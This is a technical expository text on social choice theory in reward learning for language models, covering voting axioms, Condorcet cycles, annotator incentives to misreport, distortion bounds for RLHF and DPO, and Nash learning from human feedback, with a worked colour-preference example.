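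Ge and colleagues' theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and most other convex losses. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can also fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 carefully placed responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. These results prove that bad cases exist, but not how common they are in real data.

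Unanimity is rare among thousands of annotators, so Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training on a few written principles, where each principle acts as a voter. Violating unanimity there would mean giving a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. They show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons have equal lengths and point in all directions of the feature space equally often. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail under these conditions.

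### A replacement rule and its cost

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting the reward only to the majority's preference on each pair restores pairwise majority consistency, but that every linear rule based only on majority preferences violates unanimity in some cases. When such a rule cannot produce the majority's ranking, it has to override some majority, and it cannot distinguish a majority of 51 per cent from a unanimous one.

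The replacement rule is *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by a majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could place there, given the positions already filled and all the unanimous preferences. In the colour example, blue has a score of 2, red 1 and green 0, so the rule ranks them in that order if the features allow it.

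The rule satisfies unanimity, majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, meaning that a winner never loses because someone moves it up their ranking. The rule requires more information, because developers need to know which response the majority prefers in every pair and which preferences are unanimous. It also requires more computation, because the number of small optimisation problems they have to solve grows with the square of the number of responses, up to 5,050 for 100 responses.

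The guarantee also assumes that a linear reward could produce each person's ranking. The rule violates separability, which roughly requires that if two groups each get the same result, merging them gives that result too. Another voting rule, Kemeny's, satisfies separability in the linear setting but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues present these results as theory and do not claim to outperform existing RLHF.

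Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about people's own rankings. They add a correction to each response's linear reward and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so the rewards for new responses still depend on the linear part. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, this reduced violations of unanimity and majority preference by 16 per cent compared with a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

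### How often do majorities go in circles?

A Condorcet cycle occurs when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, a reward function can agree with every majority preference if and only if there are no cycles. It also proves that, for any fixed number of annotators of at least three, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

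If three people each choose one of the six rankings of three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6 per cent. If they rank 300 responses at random, the responses can be divided into 100 separate trios, each with the same 5.6 per cent chance of a cycle. The probability that no trio has a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

The theorem also covers the Luce model, in which rankings need not be equally likely. Each response has a positive weight, and a person chooses their first place with probability proportional to the weights, then their second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Everyone draws independently using the same weights, and the ratio between the largest and smallest weight must stay below a fixed limit. If that limit is 100, the worst response beats the best more than once in 101 comparisons on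 average. Any responses added must therefore be of roughly similar quality, which is hardly true of a set that includes gibberish.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes this result as if the number of annotators were growing. Under the Luce model, adding annotators would usually have the opposite effect. If one response has twice the weight of another, each person prefers it with probability 2/3, and the majority of a large enough group almost certainly will too. With unequal weights and a fixed set of responses, majorities come to rank the responses by weight as the group grows, and cycles disappear.

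A cycle among mediocre responses may also do little harm. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them all. It is more serious if there is no Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other. Under the same assumptions, the probability that one exists also goes to zero, but much more slowly. With three annotators, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses would halve it.

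The majority preferences of the five people in the colour example contain no cycle. Rewards of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green would agree with every majority, but Bradley-Terry fitting does not produce them. This failure would remain even if cycles were rare in practice.

### One label per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it fails these axioms. They argue that labelling is expensive, so each pair of responses usually gets a label from only one person. They prove that if every pair gets exactly one label, possibly from different people for different pairs, reward fitting satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

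The proof works because, with one label per pair, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. A response that has beaten all the others therefore has the most wins and the highest Borda score. But the "majority" for each pair is one person, so the theorem guarantees agreement only with the people who happened to label the pairs, and the population may disagree with them.

In the colour example, if developers choose one person at random for each pair and use that person's label, red wins both its comparisons 40 per cent of the time and blue wins both of its comparisons 36 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the labels form a cycle and all three rewards are equal. The table shows the results when developers instead choose several of the five people separately for each pair and take their majority vote.

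| People per pair | Red first | Blue first | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With one label per pair, the population's Condorcet winner comes first in barely a third of cases. If one random person labelled all three pairs, blue would come first 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent. Having one person label every pair may be closer to the process Xiao and colleagues quote from OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction following, in which a labeller ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt.

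The assumption also applies to one prompt in isolation. When a reward model pools labels from similar prompts, the labels again average to win rates such as 0.6, and the Borda result applies again. More data makes this more likely, so the defence is weakest when feedback is unlimited.

Xiao and colleagues accept that the good result is largely a by-product of saving money. They recommend taking a majority vote when several people label each pair, then fitting the reward only to the winners. They call this Copeland RLHF because it ranks responses by Copeland score. If everyone ranks all the responses and each response can have any reward, the method satisfies unanimity and the three majority axioms in the table of tests. With linear rewards, the proof by Ge and colleagues still applies, so unanimity can fail. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already reduce labels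 to majority votes.

The drawback of majority voting is that it treats a 60 per cent majority as if it were unanimous. In the colour example, the labels would always rank blue over red, red over green and blue over green. The best-fitting reward gaps are then infinite, as with any unanimous labels, and the policy may almost never name red.

Xiao and colleagues also propose axioms for the probabilities a policy gives to its responses. RLHF reproduces the annotators' preference ratios whenever one set of rewards can express them, but it fails the third axiom, which concerns fairness between groups whose preferences no single reward can represent.

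### Richer features expose more disagreement

A reward model can distinguish responses only by differences that its features represent. Dong and colleagues show that this limit affects how much disagreement the model must reconcile. They measure a reward's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts people's choices than the true win rates would. The formula uses the KL divergence between two win rates, each treated as a distribution over two outcomes.

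Let P̃_ij be the average win rate over all pairs that look the same to the model as i and j. The excess loss is then exactly

average of KL(P_ij ‖ P̃_ij) + average of KL(P̃_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j)).

The first term is the *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different responses as the same. The second is the *agreement cost*, which comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single set of rewards. The split is exact because the model gives the same prediction for all pairs it cannot distinguish, so only their average win rate matters in the second term.

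The next table applies this to the colours, averaging over the three pairs.

| What the features distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three colours | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | Red |
| Green from the other two | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 | Red and blue |
| Red from the other two | 0.190 | 0 | 0.190 | Red |
| Blue from the other two | 0.231 | 0 | 0.231 | Blue |

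Only the features with the highest loss rank the majority's favourite alone in first place. Reward models are usually judged by how well they predict choices, and in this example that standard would favour the features that put red first.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss. One part of the bound shrinks as features become richer, while an estimate of the other part grows. The bound requires that the reward never predict a more lopsided result than P̃. They call this condition mild, but the ordinary fit to the five people violates it by predicting that blue beats green 78 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

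Experiments tested the tradeoff on simulated preferences and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). In the reported results, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the number of feature dimensions increased, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

The first two findings follow the theory, but the third needs another explanation. In the simulations, each richer set of features contained the poorer ones. A perfectly fitted reward could have left the extra features unused, so its total loss could not have risen. The increase probably came from imperfect fitting or estimation error. The experiments on real datasets used small, general-purpose sentence encoders, which are much simpler than the networks inside current reward models.

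They also ask whether training the features and the reward together over repeated rounds would find the best level of detail. In their model, each round multiplies a response's share of the data by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so when two responses have different rewards, the one with the higher reward gains share relative to the other. The process can therefore stop only when every response still in the data has the same reward. It does not guarantee that either the embedding loss or the number of cycles will fall along the way.

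Dong and colleagues call such an endpoint degenerate because the reward no longer ranks anything, but it need not be a bad outcome. Suppose the three colours start with equal shares and the factor is exp(r). After one round, red has 51 per cent, blue 38 and green 11. Because green is now below 20 per cent, the next fit ranks blue first, and over further rounds blue, the majority's favourite, takes over the entire sample. The reward is then constant because only blue is left.

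### Why annotators might misreport

Carla and Dario can put blue first by claiming to prefer green to red, but even one person lying alone can benefit. The table shows how often the best policy names each colour if one, two or all three of blue's supporters make this claim, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model.

| Who misreports | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95.5% | 4.5% | under 0.1% |
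| Carla | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| Carla and Dario | 6% | 93% | 0.4% |
| Carla, Dario and Eve | 0.4% | 93% | 6% |

Carla can raise her favourite, blue, from 4.5 to 50 per cent by giving one false answer about two colours she does not want. Ana and Bob can't retaliate in the same way, because they already rank blue last. If Eve also answers falsely, blue gains nothing and green overtakes red. The fit still respects unanimity in the reported preferences, but not in the real ones, since all five people prefer red to green.

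Rules other than Bradley-Terry fitting can also reward lying. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any non-random rule that chooses one winner, when at least three options can win, is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards lying. Copeland RLHF would make blue win in this example without anyone lying, but it must reward lying in other cases.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts the idea to language models. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can, on average, get a better policy for themselves by misreporting their preferences. A weaker version allows a gain of at most ε. If Carla values blue at 10, red at 9 and green at 0, she gains about 0.5 when only she lies. If she values red at only 1, she gains about 4.1. People who care most about the difference between the leading options therefore have the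 strongest incentive to lie.

A paid annotator who labels unrelated prompts probably has little reason to calculate this, but organised users who rate a chatbot's answers on a political question have more. Picking a person at random and following their ranking never rewards lying, and would choose blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent. Developers could approximate this rule by having one randomly chosen person judge every pair for a prompt. But if the reward model then pooled those judgments with other people's answers to similar prompts, the incentive to misreport would return.

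## How well does the result serve people on average?

A vote does not record how much each person gains or loses, so the winning response may not have the highest average utility.

### Identical votes, different averages

Utilities in the colour example run from 0 to 1. Ana and Bob value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. The table gives the average utilities for two possible sets of values for Carla, Dario and Eve.

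| Colour | Average if the trio value blue 0.6, red 0.5, green 0 | Average if the trio value blue 1, red 0.1, green 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Blue | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Green | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Red is better in the first case and blue in the second, but without noise the five people vote the same way in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that always gives the same result for the same data will get the ranking by average utility wrong for some population, even with unlimited noise-free comparisons.

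The error can be very large. Suppose Ana and Bob value red at 0.01, green at 0.005 and blue at 0, while the other three value blue at 1, red at 0.01 and green at 0. The votes are the same, but red now averages 0.01 and blue 0.60.

### What noisy choices reveal

Noisy choices can distinguish the two cases in the table. Suppose two-fifths of a large population have Ana and Bob's values and three-fifths have the trio's. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with choice sharpness β = 5, so they pick something worth 1 over something worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons.

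| | Trio slightly prefer blue to red | Trio strongly prefer blue to red |
|---|---|---|
| Red's win rate over blue, no noise | 40% | 40% |
| Red's win rate over blue, β = 5 | 62% | 40% |
| Top Borda score, no noise | Red | Red |
| Top Borda score, β = 5 | Red | Blue |

People who only slightly prefer blue often pick red by mistake, which raises red's win rate, but people who strongly prefer blue rarely make this mistake. With this much noise, RLHF gives the higher reward to the colour with the higher average utility in both cases.

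Noise does not always help this much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that with at least two types of user, every continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry, has cases where anonymous comparisons don't reveal how options rank by average utility. A method that learns from these comparisons can therefore lose average utility.

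### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, and one with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of it. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β, and that comparisons are unlimited.

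Even under these assumptions, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5 and 19.9 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority picks the special response almost every time, while the majority picks it 38 per cent of the time because they care little about the difference. Its win rate over each of the others is therefore one half. The other responses also tie with each other, so the comparisons can't be used to identify the special one. But its average utility is 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 of the others. If there are many responses, a method that has to guess will almost always miss the special one.

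Making the majority's 0.1 smaller, and shrinking the minority to keep the tie, pushes the ratio towards

D = (β/2) (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below D for large numbers of responses if each person makes one comparison. With several comparisons per person, the limit still holds for RLHF and for any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other by a majority.

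D approaches 1 as β approaches 0. When people choose very carelessly, the responses' win rates are almost proportional to differences in utility, so averaging the win rates also averages the utilities. However, estimating such small differences takes far more comparisons. As β grows, D grows roughly as β/2, and in the limit of noise-free choices, no guarantee holds for every number of responses. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people pick the worst possible response over the best one in 1 per cent of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and D about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

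A ratio can also make a small loss look large. In the tied example, the ratio gets close to 2.53 only when even the special response has an average utility near zero. The largest absolute loss in this family of populations is about 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, which occurs when the special response averages 0.42 and the others average 0.20.

### How much RLHF can lose

To find an upper limit on the loss, Gölz and colleagues trap the curved Bradley-Terry formula between straight lines. Let S = β/4, the slope of σ(βt) at t = 0, where it is steepest. Let s = σ(β) − 1/2, the slope of the straight line from the curve's midpoint to its value at t = 1. If a person values response i at x and response j at y, then

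s x − S y ≤ σ(β(x − y)) − 1/2 ≤ S x − s y.

If x is larger, the middle term is at most S(x − y), because the curve bends downwards from its steepest point. If y is larger, the middle term is at most s(x − y). Both bounds are at most S x − s y, since S is at least s. Swapping the two responses gives the lower bound.

Straight lines survive averaging, so the same inequality holds for a whole population. Writing U_i for the average utility of response i, it becomes

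s U_i − S U_j ≤ P_ij − 1/2 ≤ S U_i − s U_j.

If i wins at least half of its comparisons with j, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so U_j is at most S/s, which equals D, times U_i. At β = 5, a Condorcet winner therefore has at least 1/2.53, or 39 per cent, of the average utility of the best response. Nash learning, which trains towards a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, achieves a distortion of D in general. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the population as a whole but not groups within it.

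RLHF without a KL penalty chooses the response with the highest Borda score, which may lose to another response by a majority. The proof therefore has to use the inequality twice. Let w be the Borda winner, b the response with the highest average utility, and M the average utility of a response drawn from the sampling distribution. Averaging the inequality over all opponents gives

Borda score of w − 1/2 ≤ S U_w − s M,

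Borda score of b − 1/2 ≥ s U_b − S M.

Since w has the higher Borda score, s U_b is at most S U_w + (S − s) M. The average Borda score is one half, so the winner's is at least one half, and the first line then gives M ≤ D U_w. Substituting this into the bound on s U_b gives U_b ≤ D² U_w. RLHF's distortion without a KL limit is therefore at most D², about 6.42 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues construct populations where this distortion is close to β when β is large, about twice the unavoidable minimum. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

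*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) narrows the gap by proving that the Borda winner's distortion is at most 2D. The proof assumes that people submit complete rankings whose pairwise choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with β at least 1, unlimited voters, and no restriction on which response can win. The table compares the bounds.

| β | Best response picked over worst | Minimum for any method (D) | First bound for RLHF (D²) | Newer bound for RLHF (2D) |
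|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer bound is lower than the original only when β is above about 3.8, where choices are less noisy. Together, the two bounds show that RLHF without a KL limit never loses more than twice as much as the unavoidable worst case.

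Alipour and Goyal prove the same bound of 2D for the Copeland rule, so switching to Copeland RLHF would not improve this worst-case guarantee. Choosing a random person and following their first choice never rewards lying, but its distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses. For example, suppose 100 people each have a different favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and another response is worth 0.9 to everyone. If people almost always choose the response they value most, following a random person gives an average utility of about 0.01 instead of 0.9.

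### How a KL limit can increase the loss

These bounds assume that the policy can move to any response. Developers usually keep the policy close to the reference model, which can force it to choose between responses that the reward model has scored badly. Gölz and colleagues use a hard limit on the KL divergence, which gives the same policies as a penalty with a suitable weight τ. They prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β under such a limit.

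The paper's construction needs three responses, and the table adds names and numbers for β = 5. A small minority, here 3 per cent of people, wants something different from everyone else.

| Response | Value to 97% of people | Value to 3% of people | Average utility | Win rate over Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 50% |
| Plain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

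Ideal easily beats both of the others. Niche does slightly better against Ideal than Plain does, because the minority's strong preference outweighs the majority's occasional mistakes in Plain's favour. So if almost every comparison includes Ideal, the reward model scores Niche above Plain. People prefer Plain 71 per cent of the time when the two are compared directly, but those comparisons are too rare to reverse the ranking. This happens only when Ideal comes up more than 109 times as often as each of the others.

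Wrongly ranking Niche above Plain does no harm if the policy can answer Ideal. But suppose the reference model almost never answers Ideal and splits nearly all its probability equally between Plain and Niche. A KL divergence limit of log 2 then lets the policy put nearly all its probability on Plain or Niche, but hardly any on Ideal. RLHF puts it on Niche, which gives an average utility of about 0.03, while Plain would give 0.194.

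The loss grows quickly with β because a higher β lets a smaller minority produce the same reversal. At β = 5, the minority must exceed 2.2 per cent, and Plain can be up to 8.7 times as good as Niche. If β = 10 and the majority values Plain at 0.1, a minority of 0.016 per cent is enough, and Plain can be about 640 times as good.

"Almost never" here means with an extremely small probability. In the example with a 3 per cent minority, if the reference model gives Ideal a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, RLHF answers Niche 99 per cent of the time and delivers an average of 0.032, a sixth of what the best policy within the KL limit delivers. If that probability is one in a million, RLHF uses most of its KL allowance to raise the probability of Ideal to 7 per cent. It then delivers 0.154, compared with 0.206 for the best policy, so the ratio falls from 6 to 1.3. A particular long text can easily have a probability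 of 10⁻⁶⁰, but the reference model is much less likely to give such a low probability to a whole kind of answer that people see constantly.

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for a version of RLHF that clips the learned rewards to prevent extreme values. They find that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the reference model. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion grows in proportion to βB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. When the distributions match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee.

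This removes the exponential growth for any fixed B, but a large mismatch can still cause a significant loss. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio for Ideal is about 138 when the reference model gives it a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and about 14 when the probability is 10⁻⁶. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can keep the mismatch small by drawing both responses in each pair from the model they are about to train. They can't be sure it will be small if they reuse a public dataset of other models' answers.

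Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even for a fixed β, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They suggest this could be a problem for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same kind of reward to users' choices. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws.

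### Does noise measure strength of preference?

All these guarantees depend on the noise in people's feedback reflecting how much they care. Zhao and colleagues doubt that it does so reliably, and note that usually nobody can check whether it follows the Bradley-Terry model. Even if the noise did vary consistently with strength of preference, developers would need to know the exact relationship in advance.

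They also prove that the information can be much less useful when choices depend on the ratio of utilities instead of the difference. Suppose a person picks i over j with probability u_i/(u_i + u_j). Someone with utilities of 1 and 0.1 then makes the same choices as someone with utilities of 0.01 and 0.001, although the first person has a hundred times as much at stake. Under this rule, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies the model can choose from.

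Without noise, their lower bound grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so it doubles when there are 100 strategies instead of 25. It applies to every pretrained model and every training method, as long as the possible requests far outnumber both the strategies and the model's internal ways of telling requests apart. The requests again act as the voters, so the bound holds even if annotators agree.

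Zhao and colleagues tested whether ordinary labelling penalises a useful strategy. They collected pairs of correct answers to 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, in which one answer backtracked to check or revise its work and the other went straight to the solution. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human annotator, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Backtracking wastes time when the first attempt is right but can fix a wrong one, so a model trained on these choices could lose a strategy that helps on average. However, the experiment used only one AI judge and did not train a model on its choices.

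Ratings can capture how good people find a response, which comparisons leave out. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that uses ratings to keep distortion below a constant. The number of ratings it needs grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would take four times as many ratings. But the ratings must reflect people's actual utilities, so they have to be consistent.

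Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how often such problems arise with real opinions. They treated the possible answers to each question as responses and estimated each political group's utilities from the answers its members gave. One question asked people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from very likely to not at all likely. The third answer had the highest Borda score, but the fourth had the highest average utility. Across 1,519 questions, changing how often each answer came up for comparison could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20 per cent) and the top answer in 136 (9 per cent). These people were describing themselves rather than choosing one answer for everybody, so the figures are only a rough guide to disagreements over a chatbot's responses.

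### What annotator labels add

Most datasets treat annotators as anonymous. Recording which comparisons came from the same person recovers some of the lost information. For example, if each person picks blue over red 60 per cent of the time, someone who judges the pair twice will pick blue both times with probability 0.36, assuming independent judgments. If instead 60 per cent of people always pick blue and the rest always pick red, that probability is 0.6.

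Shirali and colleagues use such linked judgments to correct DPO. Let d be the average reward gap between two responses and V the variance of that gap across people. The win rate is then approximately

σ(d) + (1/2) σ″(d) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. The probability of two matching picks by one person, minus the square of the win rate, shows how much people's choice probabilities vary, from which the method estimates V. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured compromises that had a lower average utility, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average.

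The correction is approximate, and two judgments per person are not always enough. In the tied example where 19.9 per cent of people love the special response, a randomly chosen person who compares it twice with the same ordinary response will pick it both times with probability 0.31 and reject it both times with probability 0.31, compared with 0.25 for each if everyone were indifferent. The data would look the same if 19.9 per cent strongly disliked the special response and the rest slightly preferred it, but then it would have the lowest average utility. A third judgment distinguishes the two cases, because a person picks the special response all three times with probability 0.24 if a minority loves it and 0.19 if a minority hates it.

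With more information, developers can recover the average exactly. Suppose one person of each of n types judges every pair, and all of them follow the Bradley-Terry model. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, the odds that they all pick i rather than all picking j are

exp( nβ(U_i − U_j) ).

The logarithm of these odds, divided by n, is the average reward gap. Shirali and colleagues use this fact to build a version of DPO that converges to the policy with the highest average utility but learns only from unanimous picks. They prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that converges to that policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

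This can waste nearly all the data. If each of the five people is a separate type with β = 5, and the trio value blue at 1 and red at 0.1, all five will agree in only about one in 22,000 comparisons of red and blue. When they do agree, they choose blue 33 times as often as red, which correctly indicates that blue has the higher average value.

Shirali and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on conversations labelled by three simulated types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A standard reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and the new loss raised this to 93.9 per cent. For policies trained directly on the comparisons, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. The researchers drew simulated picks for each pair until all three types agreed, so these gains do not take into account the labels that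 were discarded.

As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the rewards, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This uses all the data but requires more training and storage, and developers must know each annotator's type.

It also requires a common unit of utility, which separate reward models lack if choice sharpness differs between types. Suppose Ana and Bob have β = 5, but Carla, Dario and Eve choose less carefully and have β = 2.5. With the same utilities as before, Ana and Bob's models score red 5 higher than blue, while the other three score blue 2.25 higher than red. The average reward is 0.65 higher for red, although blue has the higher average utility. Identifying the annotator behind each label cannot correct this error.

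## What do methods that do not fit a single reward converge to?

Fitting a reward reduces a table of win rates to one number per response, which puts red above blue in the colour example. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) keeps the win rates by training a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates how often people pick the first. The method then looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

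### A game between two policies

If one policy π writes the first answer and another policy π′ writes the second, the first wins with probability

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ_i Σ_j π_i π′_j P_ij.

Treat this as a game in which two players each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is this probability, and the second player gets the rest. Nash learning picks the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

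maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

A policy that plays against itself wins half the time, because P_ij + P_ji = 1. An opponent can always copy the policy, so no policy can guarantee more than half. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the highest win rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest the second player can hold them to. The game is the same for both players, so this rate is one half, and some policy guarantees it. If both players use that policy, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

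In the colour example, a policy that always answers blue wins 60 per cent of comparisons against red or green and 50 per cent against blue, so it wins at least half against any policy. A policy that sometimes answers red or green, with combined probability q, wins only a fraction 0.5 − 0.1q of comparisons against the policy that always answers blue, so always answering blue is the only equilibrium.

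The result is different when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier population of three equal groups, red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, each two-thirds of the time. A policy that favours one colour loses to whichever colour beats that one, so the equilibrium policy names each colour a third of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on comparisons from both populations with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a Nash-type method. For the five people, the model named blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. For the population with cyclic preferences, it named each colour about a third of the time.

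More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that when no two responses tie, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists.

### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists already knew this solution as the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. A lottery here is a probability distribution over candidates. Let M_ij be the number of voters who prefer i to j minus the number who prefer j to i. A lottery p is maximal if

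Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j M_ij ≥ 0 for every other lottery q.

With n voters, M_ij = n(2P_ij − 1), so this condition is the same as winning at least half of all comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues extend the equivalence to people who are indifferent between two responses, as long as they pick between the two at random.

The connection gives Nash learning some good properties. Adding copies of a response does not help or hurt its rivals, so red would still get no probability if navy were added to the colours. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries.

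However, a drawback of maximal lotteries is that moving a response up in people's rankings can reduce its probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists monotonicity, the axiom that rules this out, among those that maximal lotteries violate. Suppose red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, each with a win rate of 60 per cent. The equilibrium gives each colour a third. If one person in ten then moves red from just below green to just above it, red beats green 70 per cent of the time. Red and green fall to 25 per cent each, and blue rises to 50 per cent because green, the only colour that beats blue, has become a weaker option.

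### What the KL penalty changes

Without a penalty there can be many equilibria. If two responses tie and beat everything else, any mixture of them is one. Munos and colleagues therefore charge each player for leaving the reference model, which makes the first player's payoff

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, because there is now only one best reply to each opponent. That reply is the penalised optimum from RLHF, with the win rate against that opponent as the reward. If two different policies were both equilibria, each would have to be a best reply to itself and to the other, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Each policy would then have two best replies, which contradicts uniqueness.

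Since the equilibrium policy π* is the best reply to itself, it satisfies

π*_i ∝ π_ref,i exp( Σ_j π*_j P_ij / τ ).

This is the IPO formula, with the policy's own answers in place of the sampling distribution μ. The table shows its solution for the five people, using a reference model that names each colour a third of the time.

| Penalty weight τ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
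| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

At τ = 0.1, IPO with equal sampling produces red 65 per cent of the time, so changing the opponent is enough to put blue first. But at τ = 1, Nash learning also puts red slightly ahead. Red has a higher average win rate than blue whenever green makes up more than 20 per cent of the opponent's answers, and a penalty weight above about 0.43 keeps green above that level. A Condorcet winner is therefore guaranteed to come first only when the penalty is weak enough.

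### How Nash-MD reaches the equilibrium

Simple self-play, in which a model keeps training against its latest version, can cycle without converging. Suppose people prefer blue to red, green to blue, and red to green. A model that leans towards red will then shift to blue, then green, then red again. In many such methods, only the average of all past policies converges. Using that average can mean storing and running many past versions of a language model, which is expensive.

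Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), in which the current policy itself converges. Each step first blends the current policy with the reference model:

π̄_i ∝ π_t,i^(1−ητ) π_ref,i^(ητ),

where η is the step size. The next policy then raises the probability of responses that do well against this blend:

π_(t+1),i ∝ π̄_i exp( η P(i ≻ π̄) ).

The proof tracks the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy. Each step multiplies it by at most 1 − ητ and adds at most 2η². If the step size is 2/(τ(t + 2)), the divergence after T steps is no more than

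8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 800 steps at τ = 1, but 80,000 at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01. The bound gives no guarantee for τ = 0.

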